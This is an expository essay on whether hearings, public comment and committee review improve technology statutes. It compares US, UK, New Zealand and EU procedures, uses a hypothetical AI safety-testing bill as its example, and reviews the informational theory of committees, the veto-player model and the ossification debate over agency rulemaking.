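# Do Hearings, Comment Periods and Committee Review Improve Technology Legislation?

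## What the procedures are and what a better statute would mean

Deliberative procedure is the set of formal steps a legislature or agency takes to gather information and arguments before it adopts a measure. At a hearing, legislators question witnesses. In committee review, a small group of legislators examines and amends a bill. During public comment, anyone may write to an agency about a rule it plans to issue. Technology laws normally go through the same steps as other laws, and people disagree about what the steps achieve. Some say they catch mistakes and produce better laws. Others say they mostly slow laws down and give opponents a place to fight them. A third, more recent view is that artificial intelligence changes too fast for the usual timetable.

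The dispute covers two kinds of law. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies issue rules using powers that statutes give them. In the United States, the two go through very different procedures, which a hypothetical law on AI safety testing can illustrate.

### A testing bill in Congress

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives wants developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities before release and give the results to the government. Nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel help draft the bill. At this stage the member decides whom to consult for information, quite possibly including the companies the bill would regulate. The Speaker then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it.

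From here the committee chair, who always belongs to the majority party, has the most control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's own research staff, committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair picks the few that get formal attention. If the chair holds a hearing on the testing bill, the committee might invite a Commerce Department official, an AI company executive and a researcher who evaluates models. Each gives a short oral statement, submits a longer written one and answers questions. The hearing can make technical facts public, such as how long a test takes or what it fails to detect. Members and staff also learn a lot in informal briefings, and a bill can move forward without a hearing.

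The next step is markup, the meeting at which committee members propose amendments and vote on them. The chair chooses the starting text, which may be the original bill or a new draft. Members can base amendments on whatever they have learned, but each amendment needs a majority, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to approve the bill. If they approve it, they report it to the full House, normally with a written explanation.

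The majority's leaders decide which bills come to the House floor and how they are considered. A bill with wide support can pass under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. A contested bill usually needs a "special rule", a House resolution (unrelated to agency rules) that sets the terms of debate. The Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, writes it. In 2025 the committee barred all amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members’ Power to Change Bills* (2026). A member who knew of a flaw in the testing bill but sat on a different committee would probably have no chance to put a correction to a vote.

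The Senate gives individual members more power. One senator's objection can stop a bill from coming up by unanimous consent, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, by trading amendments or through a conference committee of members from each. Finally, the president must sign the bill or Congress must override a veto. Each stage is a veto point, where a person or group can stop or stall the bill.

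"Regular order" is the term members of Congress use for the process of hearing, markup, report, open floor debate and agreement between the chambers. Oleszek (2020) points out in *The “Regular Order”* that neither the Constitution nor the rules of either chamber define the term. Even in the heyday of regular order, from about 1915 to 1970, deliberation was not fully open, because committee chairs, who owed their posts to seniority, could block bills they disliked. One chair of the Rules Committee told his colleagues, "I am the Committee; in me reposes absolute obstructive powers."

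Party leaders have since taken over much of that control and often bypass the committees. In the early 1990s, about 9% of the bills the House took up under special rules had not come out of a committee, compared with 30% in the 2010s. Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the Rules Committee, counted 47% in 2021–22 and 37% partway through the next Congress.

### The testing rule at an agency

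If the bill passes and leaves the Commerce Department to decide which tests developers must run, the department has to use notice and comment, the Administrative Procedure Act's procedure for most agency rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the sequence. The department publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the statute that authorises it. Anyone may then send written comments. The department reviews them, makes any changes it wants, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its purpose and answers to the significant comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

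The Act does not fix the length of the comment period. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, agencies typically allow at least 30 days, while an executive order recommends 60 or more. The department controls the draft and the decision but cannot choose who comments, so a rival laboratory or a retired engineer can file on the same terms as the largest developer.

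The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the proposed and final versions of significant rules, checks any cost-benefit analysis and collects the views of other agencies. A judge can later vacate a rule because the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step. An agency may go straight to a final rule if the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it can issue guidance documents without asking for comment.

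### Other legislatures, and fast tracks

In the United Kingdom the government controls the timetable of the House of Commons, so the gaps between a bill's stages are the ordinary protection for scrutiny. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the usual gaps as two weeks before the first main debate, about a week before the committee examines the text, and another week before the bill returns to the whole House. The House of Lords, where the government has no built-in majority, generally waits 14 days before each of those last two stages. The European Union gathers much of its evidence before a bill exists. The European Commission, which in principle has the sole right to propose EU laws, is supposed to consult the public and assess a proposal's likely impact before making it. Under the ordinary legislative procedure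 (OLP), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then negotiate the text, mostly in closed meetings with the Commission called trilogues. There were 973 trilogues in 2019–24, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). In that term, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

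A fast-track procedure skips or shortens some of the usual stages, and these procedures differ widely in what they cut. Suspension of the rules in the US House mainly cuts floor debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) found that in 2023–24 the House took up 681 of its 1,032 measures (66%) this way and spent about 12 minutes on each. But committees had already voted to report 74% of those measures.

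New Zealand's version, called urgency, can remove committee review. A government with a simple majority can move a bill through its stages back to back, and if the motion covers the first and second readings, the bill never reaches a select committee, the body that hears the public. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, counted 88 such cases between 1987 and 2010. Recent numbers are higher, though they depend on the counting method. In *Concern as number of laws rushed through parliament surges*, the public broadcaster RNZ cites parliamentary library figures showing that 17.4% of the bills passed in the current parliament up to 2 July 2026 went through every stage at once. Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better* puts the share at 20%, leaving out budget measures and bills carried over from the previous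 parliament. When it also counts milder forms of urgency, such as extra sitting hours, the share is 59%, down from 70% in the previous parliament. Ministers defend the practice by saying that most urgent bills had been through a select committee and that urgency only added time in the chamber.

British governments have fast-tracked bills for both routine and political reasons. Some bills correct a drafting error or respond to a court judgment. The Coronavirus Act 2020 took six days from introduction to passing both Houses, according to the House of Lords Library. A Lords committee has singled out the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as a bill that ministers rushed because they wanted to look decisive after dogs had attacked several children. The committee wants fast-tracked Acts to carry a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Parliament renews it.

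In the EU, haste can affect the evidence as well as the debate. The European Parliament's rules of procedure (2024) allow it to decide urgently on a proposal because of "unforeseen developments". Files settled without any trilogue rose from 28 of 401 in 2014–19 to 118 of 415 in 2019–24, partly because Parliament used the urgent route more often. The Commission has also omitted impact assessments and public consultations on grounds of urgency. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) covers three sets of proposals for which it did so, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft of the corporate sustainability proposals. The Ombudsman found maladministration, partly because the Commission had never defined urgency.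 The criteria for urgency that the Commission published in April 2026 include a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could apply to almost any proposal.

### Five measures of quality

Legislative quality has at least five common measures, and a statute can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Clear drafting is the only one of these qualities that a reader can judge on the day a bill passes. A company can work out whether it has to comply if the testing bill covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, but not if it covers "powerful AI". A clear bill isn't necessarily useful, though, because Congress could set a precise threshold that covers only harmless models.

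Survival in court is a harder test, and good preparation might help a law pass it. A constitutional lawyer at a hearing could warn, for example, that a clause forcing developers to publish opinions about the dangers of their products might not survive a free speech challenge. But a statute that imposes no real duties will also survive for decades, because it gives nobody a reason to sue.

Researchers can also count corrective amendments. In 2010, New Zealand's parliament passed a bill to fix an omission in its 2009 Immigration Act. But legislatures often amend important laws because circumstances change and people care about the result, and they leave alone laws that no longer matter. A later vote to lower the testing threshold could be a correction of a mistake or a sensible response to better models, and a raw count would not distinguish between them. A deadlocked legislature may also leave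 an obvious error uncorrected.

Compliance is the extent to which people do what the law requires, for instance whether every developer files its test results on time. They may comply because the duty is trivial. If each company designs its own test, a perfect filing rate is little evidence of safety. Compliance may also be poor because the agency has too few inspectors.

The last measure, whether a statute achieves its aim, is closest to what most people mean by a good law. For the testing bill, success would mean that fewer dangerous models reach the public. Nobody can observe how many would have been released without the law, and some developers would have run the tests anyway. A statute could also score well on this measure by achieving a harmful aim. Results take time to appear, so for AI statutes that are only a year or two old, drafting and early lawsuits may be the only evidence available.

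Some definitions of legislative quality include the procedure. McLeay and her co-authors list ten criteria of good lawmaking, including time for scrutiny and a chance for citizens to take part. Both are reasonable to want from a parliament, and a hurried law may deserve criticism for lacking them whatever its text is like. But if participation is part of what makes a law good, then procedures that add participation improve laws by definition. To find out whether hearings produce better statutes, a researcher has to measure the quality of the statutes separately from the procedure.

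### The selection problem

Even with a good measure, comparing fast laws with slow ones can mislead because the two groups of bills differ before any procedure begins. The six invented bills below illustrate this selection problem. The last column shows information that researchers can never observe.

| Bill | Why it took its route | Route | Corrections within five years | Corrections on the other route |
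|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a federal testing laboratory | Nobody objects | Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Extend a reporting deadline | Nobody objects | Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict AI agents after a major accident | Crisis | Fast | 9 | 7 |
| License high-risk models | Contested | Full | 5 | 8 |
| Set liability for AI harms | Contested | Full | 4 | 7 |
| Require safety testing | Contested | Full | 3 | 5 |

Full procedure would have spared the crisis bill two corrections, and it spared each contested bill two or three. The fast bills still needed fewer corrections on average than the others, three against four, because they included the easy bills, which would have needed none on either route. Leaving out the easy bills overstates the benefit of full procedure. The one remaining fast bill needed nine corrections, five more than the others' average, which is about twice the true effect. Legislators wrote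 that bill in a crisis, when they knew little, and it would have had problems at any speed.

Both distortions occur in practice. House leaders choose bills for suspension because they expect two-thirds of members to agree, and many of these bills do things like name federal buildings. The pattern is more mixed in New Zealand, where 55 bills skipped select committee between 1996 and 2010. McLeay and her co-authors identified a reason for the haste in 19 cases, such as fixing an anomaly or heading off speculation, and found none in 27. The other nine were tax measures, which governments there have traditionally hurried. Opposition parties let eight of the 19 explained bills through their final vote unopposed, but only four of the 27 unexplained ones, so the fast track was used for a good deal of contested policy as well as for repairs. The researchers heard in interviews that rushed bills had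 shortcomings and often needed amending, but concluded that they would need much more research to tell whether urgency usually harms quality.

A change in parliamentary rules partly avoids the problem, because it can alter the route that bills take without altering the bills. New Zealand allowed longer sittings from 2011, and the share of bills that passed through all stages at once fell from 10.0% in the 2008–11 parliament to 3.1% in the next. The comparison is still imperfect, because a new government took office in 2008 and was in a hurry to carry out its programme, as new governments usually are.

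### Why evidence about rules only partly applies to statutes

Agency rules are easier to study than statutes. An agency publishes a proposal, the comments and a final version, so a researcher can compare the three and see what changed. A bill's text may change in a private meeting that leaves no record.

The legal consequences also differ. An agency that ignores a serious comment risks losing its rule in court. Congress has no duty to answer a witness, and courts do not ordinarily strike down a statute because a committee held no hearing, since the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures. Comments get some of their force from the threat of a lawsuit. That threat is also part of the argument, known as ossification, that procedural burdens make agencies issue fewer rules or avoid the process.

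Agencies and Congress also do different work. Agency staff are often specialists filling in details within limits that Congress has set, and a commenter who shows that a test does not work may change their minds. Legislators are still deciding whether to regulate at all, and they need votes, so they might hear the same evidence and set it aside for a bargain over something else. Studies finding that agencies improve rules after reading comments would be good evidence that outsiders know things officials do not, which probably holds for Congress too. They would be much weaker evidence that a committee would act on what it heard.

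## The case that hearings, comments and committees improve laws

People who defend deliberative procedure start from the fact that legislators do not know what a bill will do. Legislators vote on a text, but they and their voters care about its effects, which also depend on how courts read it, what agencies choose to do and how the economy changes. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, wrote this as x = p + w, where p is the policy, x is its outcome and w is whatever legislators cannot foresee. Their paper set out the informational theory of committees, which holds that legislatures use committees so that some members will find out about w on behalf of the rest. They expected the benefits to be greatest in periods of policy innovation, when nobody has much experience of similar laws, as is the case with most technology bills.

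### What a hearing is worth

Suppose the AI testing rule has a 0.5 probability of working. If it works, society gains 100 units because developers catch dangerous models before release. If it fails, society loses 80 units in wasted money and delayed products. Passing the rule without learning more has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so a legislature should pass it rather than do nothing.

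Now the legislature holds a hearing with one witness, an independent engineer who is right 80 per cent of the time, and passes the rule only if she says it will work. It passes a working rule with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a failing one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The expected gain is 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 32, so the hearing is worth 22, before accounting for the time it takes.

All of that benefit comes from stopping bills. The engineer saves 32 by blocking four out of five failing rules and loses 10 by mistakenly blocking one working rule in five. A bill that dies after a hearing can therefore mean that the procedure worked. Hearings can also lead to repairs. If the committee could fix half of the failing rules she correctly flags, and each then gained the full 100, the expected gain would rise from 32 to 52.

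A hearing helps only if it can change the decision. This rule is worth passing only if its chance of working is above 80/180, or about 44 per cent. With a witness who was right 55 per cent of the time, a "no" would leave the chance at 45 per cent, so the legislature should pass the rule anyway. A hearing is also worthless if the possible gain and loss are very unequal. If a working rule gained 400, even the good engineer's "no" would not justify dropping it. Hearings are most useful on close decisions, with witnesses who know much more than the members.

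### Witnesses with a stake in the answer

Suppose the witness runs a company that sells AI tests. She profits from the rule, so she says "yes" whatever the truth is. Her testimony leaves the chance of success at 0.5, so the legislature's expected gain falls back to 10 and the hearing is worth nothing.

Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* uses a game in which a decision-maker must judge which of two equally likely states of the world is true. Neutral witnesses are right 80 per cent of the time, and she ignores advocates because their testimony is the same in either state. One neutral witness raises her chance of a correct decision from 50 to 80 per cent. A second adds nothing, because if the two disagree her chance is back to 50 per cent. A third raises her chance to about 90 per cent.

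The committee members in Park's game may not want neutral witnesses, though. The chair picks two witnesses and the minority member picks one, and each gains some publicity from inviting an advocate. If the right policy is worth 1 to a member, a publicity gain above 0.3 per advocate is enough to make all three witnesses advocates, even if the two members agree on policy. All three will be neutral only if the gain is below about 0.05. Disagreement lowers both thresholds. In a laboratory version of the game with student subjects, Park found that polarisation could make hearings less informative, but that a moderate amount gave the minority member a reason to invite a neutral witness who might change the decision-maker's mind.

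Adding an opponent who always says "no" does not solve the problem, since the legislature then hears two predictable answers. Evidence that witnesses can hide but cannot fake is more useful. Suppose the testing company has run a trial whose result matches the truth 80 per cent of the time. The company will publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. A legislature that knows the trial took place can treat silence as bad news and pass the rule only if it sees a good result. The legislature's expected gain is 32 again, even though its only witness has an obvious financial interest.

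This works less well if the legislature does not know whether there was a trial. Suppose there is an even chance that the company ran one. If the company reports nothing, it could have had a bad result or run no trial, and the chance that the rule works falls to 40 per cent, below the break-even point. The legislature therefore passes the rule only when it sees a good result, and its expected gain is 16. An opponent can help, such as a developer who dislikes the rule and would find and publish a bad result. If neither side produces anything, the legislature can infer that there was no trial and return to its original odds, which raises its expected gain to 21.

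This is a good argument for cross-examination and for hearing from both sides. It also supports public comment, because an agency, unlike a committee chair, cannot choose who gives evidence. If an opponent files an unfavorable trial result, the agency will find it hard to ignore.

Even people who have a stake in the outcome and cannot prove what they know may give legislators useful information. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran a laboratory experiment in which two biased committee members advised a legislature. Their advice improved its decisions, though more extreme biases made the advice less informative.

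### Why a committee would do the work

Finding witnesses and reading trial data still takes time that members could spend on something else. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee can spend resources to learn w, for example by holding hearings or assigning staff to study the problem. The rest of the chamber, called the floor, sees whether the committee did the work but not what it learned. The committee also wants a somewhat different outcome from the floor, so the floor cannot simply trust what the committee reports.

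Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the committee's preferred outcome is 0.1 away from the floor's. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and what it wanted. If the floor can rewrite the bill, the committee cannot credibly report the exact value of w, because it would gain by shading the number in its own favour. The most it can get across is whether w is above or below 0.7. If the floor has to accept or reject the bill as written, which Congress calls a closed rule, the committee gets more of what it wants, but the bill also reflects more of what it knows. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas give these figures:

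| Situation | Floor's expected loss | Most the committee would pay to learn w |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies the bill | 0.083 | n/a |
| Committee studies it, floor can amend freely | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Committee studies it, floor cannot amend | 0.015 | 0.088 |

The full chamber does best when it gives up its right to amend the committee's bill. The average outcome then moves 0.1 towards the committee's preference, but the bill is based on much better information, and the committee is willing to put more effort into studying it. If holding hearings reduced the committee's payoff by 0.07, it would hold them only under a closed rule, which bars amendments. When the chamber can amend freely, both sides gain equally from the information but only the committee does the work, so committees study bills less than they should.

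The theory is awkward for admirers of regular order because it justifies limiting open floor debate to support expert committees. But it only partly supports today's House leaders. Giving up the power to amend makes sense for the floor if the committee has studied the bill and wants roughly what the floor wants. When leaders bar amendments to a bill that never went through committee, the floor gives up that power without the benefit of committee study.

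Gilligan and Krehbiel's example of the bargain working is energy policy in the 1970s. Several sessions of Congress had ended without the national energy law that many people wanted. In 1977 the House set up a temporary energy committee with extra staff, which made the subject easier to study, and with more moderate members than many of the committees that had been fighting over it. The House then barred floor amendments other than the committee's own, and the legislation eventually passed. This is one case, chosen because it fits, and a new president was also pushing hard for an energy bill. It shows that a legislature can pass a complicated bill this way, but not that the resulting law was good.

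### Why an extreme committee might still be believed

In the model, when amendments are open, the floor learns nothing from the bill of a committee whose preferences are too far from its own. In the example above, this happens once the gap reaches 0.25. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) showed that if testimony has some real content and hearings are costly, even an extreme committee can convey useful information, partly through its decision to hold a hearing at all. Scholars had often played down hearings as a source of information because committee members rarely seemed persuaded by them, but Diermeier and Feddersen argued that hearings may inform the floor instead.

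Suppose the committee has privately learned whether the testing rule works, but wants it passed either way. It values passage at 50 and the time and effort of a hearing at 20. The floor is sceptical and will pass the rule only if there is a hearing and the independent engineer says "yes". If the rule works, there is an 80 per cent chance that she supports it, so the committee expects to gain 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20 from a hearing. If the rule does not work, the chance is 20 per cent and the committee expects to lose 10, so it drops the bill. The committee therefore holds hearings only on rules that work, which raises the floor's expected gain from 32 to 40.

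This argument depends on hearings taking time and resources. If they took none, the committee would also hold them on bad rules, hoping a witness would mistakenly support the rule. The argument also depends on the floor paying attention to the testimony. If the floor passed every rule that had a hearing, the committee would soon hold hearings on bad rules too.

### What lawmakers owe the people they bind

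These arguments depend on legislators learning something from hearings, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes one that does not. In *Principles of Legislation* (2006), he starts from the point that a law affects the freedom and interests of everyone in the community, so legislators should not make it carelessly or in haste.

Waldron develops the argument in his lectures *The Rule of Law and the Measure of Property* (2011). Every law has opponents who must obey it anyway. Because they dispute that the law is right, the legislature needs another reason why it is fair to make them comply. For Waldron, that reason is how the legislature made the law. The opponents had representatives with an equal vote, in an institution that exists to make law openly. A court can also change the law for everyone, but it does so after hearing only the two parties to a case.

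Waldron calls the steps that give a statute this standing "legislative due process". They include a second chamber, a written text as the focus of debate, clause-by-clause consideration, publicity, and enough time for people inside and outside the legislature to think. Time is only a drawback in the informational theory, but Waldron considers it part of what makes the result count as law rather than a decree. He thinks international indexes of the rule of law should mark New Zealand down sharply for its use of urgency.

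He had made a related complaint in a 2008 lecture. The Maxim Institute press release *International Expert Warns New Zealand's Law-Making Process Is In Grave Danger* (2008) quotes him as saying that New Zealand had "stripped safeguard after safeguard away" from its legislative process. He said its defenders justified each loss by pointing to another country that managed without that safeguard, and never considered the losses together.

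Waldron thinks societies must be able to change their laws as circumstances change, and he does not favour delay for its own sake. He rejects the idea that legislatures should slow down further to suit investors who want certainty. He also accepts that due process makes it harder to hold a coalition together long enough to pass anything.

His argument would hold even if hearings rarely changed a bill, but it is weaker for hearings held purely for show. If ministers have settled every word in advance, testifying gives an opponent little reason to accept the result, because the testimony had no chance of mattering. The argument also has little bearing on whether the law will work, so someone who cares only about results could accept all of it and still prefer the faster route.

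### What the theory predicts

Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) contrasts the informational theory with the common view that Congress is organised mainly for logrolling, in which members trade votes for each other's favourite projects. If Congress is organised for logrolling, the agriculture committee should be full of members who want more farm spending than the rest of the chamber does. If it is organised to gather information, most committees should resemble the chamber, because the floor learns more from members who share its aims, and closed rules should go mainly to committees and sponsors the floor has reason to trust.

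Some evidence supports the informational theory of legislation. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used House roll-call votes and found that bills with unbiased sponsors tended to go to roughly unbiased committees, and that bills from more extreme sponsors were less likely to get a closed rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel point to the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, whose 42-year run of closed rules on tax bills ended in the mid-1970s, after it had become larger, more junior and more liberal. But a biased committee is not clear evidence against the theory. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, by Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, showed that a legislature that depends on an interested lobbyist for its facts may do best with a biased committee. A House organised exactly as the theory implies could also still pass bad laws.

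Predictions about the laws themselves are more useful for judging procedure. After researchers account for the selection problem, bills that went through hearings and markup should need fewer corrections for unforeseen effects. The difference should be largest for bills with uncertain consequences, and close to zero where members had already made up their minds. We should also expect agencies to change their proposals when comments contain new facts they can check. Mass comment campaigns should change little, because copies of the same letter add no new information.

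On Diermeier and Feddersen's account, bills from extreme committees should do better on the floor after a hearing, although chairs may also choose to hold hearings on bills they already expect to pass. If Park is right, neutral witnesses should become rarer as the parties move apart and publicity becomes more valuable, which researchers can check against records such as the 755,540 witnesses catalogued by Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*

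Waldron's argument is mostly about fairness, but part of it can be tested. He cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy in the 1830s, who thought that people on the losing side would respect a law passed by an elected majority because they might soon be the majority and want the same respect for their own laws. If careful procedure strengthens that attitude, opponents should comply more readily with a law that went through every stage than with a similar law that the legislature rushed, even if testimony did not change the text of either law.

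## The case that procedure mainly delays laws and helps their opponents

A stage that stops bad bills can also stop good ones. The hearing with the independent engineer was worth holding because she was usually right and the legislature acted on her answer. Critics of deliberative procedure think few stages work like that. They argue that people who stop a bill usually do so because they dislike it, and that the bills that survive pass late.

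### Veto points

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the best-known theory of these obstacles in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group who has to agree before the law can change. Each accepts only changes they prefer to current law, so a new law can pass only if all of them prefer it.

Suppose legislators could rate the strictness of AI testing from 0 to 10, and current law is at 2. The House would most like 8, the Senate 6 and the president 3, and each prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. Both chambers would accept anything above 2, but the president would accept nothing above 4. The new law will therefore end up between 2 and 4, although both chambers want something much stricter. If a committee chair whose ideal is 1 can refuse to schedule the bill, nothing passes, because the chair prefers current law to any stricter one.

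A chair whose ideal is 5 would make no difference, because that chair would accept everything the president accepts. The number of veto points is therefore a poor guide to how hard a law is to pass, because an extra one matters only if it gives power to somebody who wants less change than the people already involved. Hearings and comment periods are not veto points in themselves. Witnesses and commenters cannot stop anything, but the chair who decides whether to hold the hearing can, and so can the judge who later decides whether the agency answered the comments.

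### What five stages do to a bill

A bill that is likely to survive each stage can still be unlikely to become law. If it has an 80 per cent chance at each of five stages, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Opponents can also choose which stage to contest. If they concentrate on one committee and cut the bill's chance there to 40 per cent, its overall chance falls to about 16 per cent. To make up for that, supporters would have to raise its chance at each of the other four stages to about 95 per cent.

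This calculation assumes that surviving one stage does not make a bill more likely to survive the next. If the same party leaders control every stage, a bill they support at the first stage will probably survive the rest, and its overall chance of passing could be close to 80 per cent. When leaders bypass a committee, they remove a stage they do not fully control.

Defenders of procedure can use the same arithmetic. If good bills survive each of five stages 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 60 per cent, then 59 per cent of the good bills and 8 per cent of the bad ones become law. If members introduced equal numbers of each, about 88 per cent of the resulting laws would be good, compared with half if every bill passed.

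The table below starts with 100 good bills and 100 bad ones. As with the testing rule in the previous section, a good law benefits society by 100 units and a bad one harms it by 80.

| Stages | Good bills passed | Bad bills passed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 73 | 22 | 5,562 |
| 5 | 59 | 8 | 5,283 |
| 10 | 35 | 1 | 3,438 |

Three stages work best here, because each further stage loses more value from good laws than it saves by stopping bad ones. If a bad law did only 10 units of harm, having no stages would be best, so procedure is easiest to justify where a bad law would do serious harm.

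The benefit depends on the gap between a good bill's 90 per cent chance of passing each stage and a bad bill's 60 per cent chance. If both had an 80 per cent chance, five stages would cut the net gain from 2,000 to 655. Much of the disagreement about procedure is about the size of that gap, which is hard to measure because nobody can see how a bill that failed would have worked.

### Procedure as a way to bind later officials

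Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that slowness is part of what legislators want. The coalition that passes a statute cannot supervise the agency every day and may lose the next election, but it can write procedures that keep the agency attentive to the groups that won when the statute passed. If the coalition behind the testing law wanted to protect large developers, it could make the Commerce Department consult a panel of them before changing any test. A later department that wanted tougher tests would have to go through the panel first. Public notice also gives politicians time to step in before an agency settles on a policy they dislike.

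The Administrative Procedure Act may be an example. In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Bagley (2019) cites the same three scholars' later explanation of why Congress passed the Act so easily in 1946. Supporters of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's expansion of the federal government, feared that a Republican might soon win the presidency. They expected the courts to use the Act's procedures to protect New Deal programmes. Roosevelt had vetoed a similar bill in 1940, when he was running the agencies.

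On this theory, procedure protects whatever the last winners wanted, which could be strict regulation. Bagley accepts that this happens but argues that procedure favours inaction overall.

### Ossification

Law professor Thomas McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that notice and comment had become so loaded with extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that it was losing its advantage over making policy case by case. He warned that agencies were starting to look for ways around it that involved the public less. He credited the word "ossification" to Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

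McGarity mainly blamed the courts. Under "hard look" review, which federal judges developed around 1970, an agency has to explain its decision in detail and consider alternatives, or a judge may send the rule back. Officials cannot know which comments a judge will later consider important, so they have a reason to prepare long answers to most of them. They may also decide that writing a rule is not worth the trouble. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the federal car safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over recalls. They also found that the agency came to rely almost entirely on recalls, which can fix a defect only after the cars are on the road.

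Trial-type hearings can be slower still. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration began a proceeding to decide what percentage of peanut butter had to be peanuts. The leading brands contained 87 per cent, and the agency eventually asked for 90. The proceeding produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages and ended in 1970, though part of the delay arose because officials treated the rule as a low priority.

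In 2017 Republicans in Congress proposed oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important new rules. Democrats objected that this would slow down or prevent regulation. Bagley asks why, if Democrats believed that, they showed so little interest in removing existing procedures that had the same effect. Politicians on both sides seemed to agree that extra procedure slows or prevents regulation.

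Bagley describes how the requirements accumulated. Since 1980 agencies have had to justify collecting information from the public, get White House approval for significant rules, study the effects on small businesses, consult state and local governments about rules that cost them money, and answer formal complaints about the quality of their data. He compares this to businesses' complaints about regulation, that no single requirement is especially objectionable but together they stop things getting done.

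He identifies three ways in which the total helps opponents:

- Procedures use up the time of a few overworked managers, so even a small requirement can hold up several projects.
- Delay gives opponents time to lobby, and perhaps to wait for an election that replaces the officials behind the rule.
- Some procedures create gatekeepers. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds, and in the White House about four dozen staff review between 415 and 831 significant actions a year.

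Agencies that do nothing have much less to fear from the courts. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency had to reconsider but had no deadline, and it still had not regulated them when President George W. Bush left office.

There are several replies to Bagley. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House review office under President Obama, wrote that what outsiders see as delay is usually continuing discussion of a rule's substance. Another law professor, Aaron Nielson, has pointed out that making rules hard to withdraw can be useful, because companies will invest in complying with rules they expect to last. A developer might build an expensive testing laboratory only if it thought the next administration would struggle to repeal the testing rule. Bagley thinks such cases are rare.

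Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, supports Bagley's aims but says he does not explain where to find the procedures that bind agencies now. She finds them in the Administrative Procedure Act itself. Relying on the Act's text would be a substantial change, since it is short and judges added many of the duties Bagley complains about.

His argument has spread beyond law schools. Writers such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have used it to explain why liberal governments struggle to get things done, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Another of the center's essays argues that the later additions cost a lot and do little to improve policy or prevent corruption, though it concedes that the numbers come mostly from construction and infrastructure and are harder to find for other kinds of regulation.

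### How long rules take

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee have carried out the main statistical tests of ossification. Their 2010 paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 to compare proposals that faced extra requirements, such as White House review, with proposals that did not. The extra requirements did not slow rules down significantly and may have sped them up, though this effect faded and perhaps reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. The Yackees suggest that agencies may prioritize a rule when Congress or the president attaches procedures to it.

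That study began after ossification had supposedly set in. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compares the years up to 1975, before that point, with the years after, using the 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. The department manages federal land, wildlife and mining, among other things, and its main agencies existed throughout the period.

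| Measure | 1950–75 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules completed within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules completed within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Excluding the early 1950s, when the department mostly ignored notice and comment, it also issued over 50 per cent more proposals a year in the later period. It did not issue more policy by other means, such as press releases or internal orders. Only 17 rules took five years or more. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

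But the department did slow down a lot. The share of rules it completed within 200 days fell by half. The Yackees think the extra time may have had some benefit, because final rules from the 1950s often gave no sign of what the public had said. By 1986, a single rule about signs and structures in a Washington park came with nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments. Longer explanations make it easier to hold officials to account, but they are not proof that the rules worked better.

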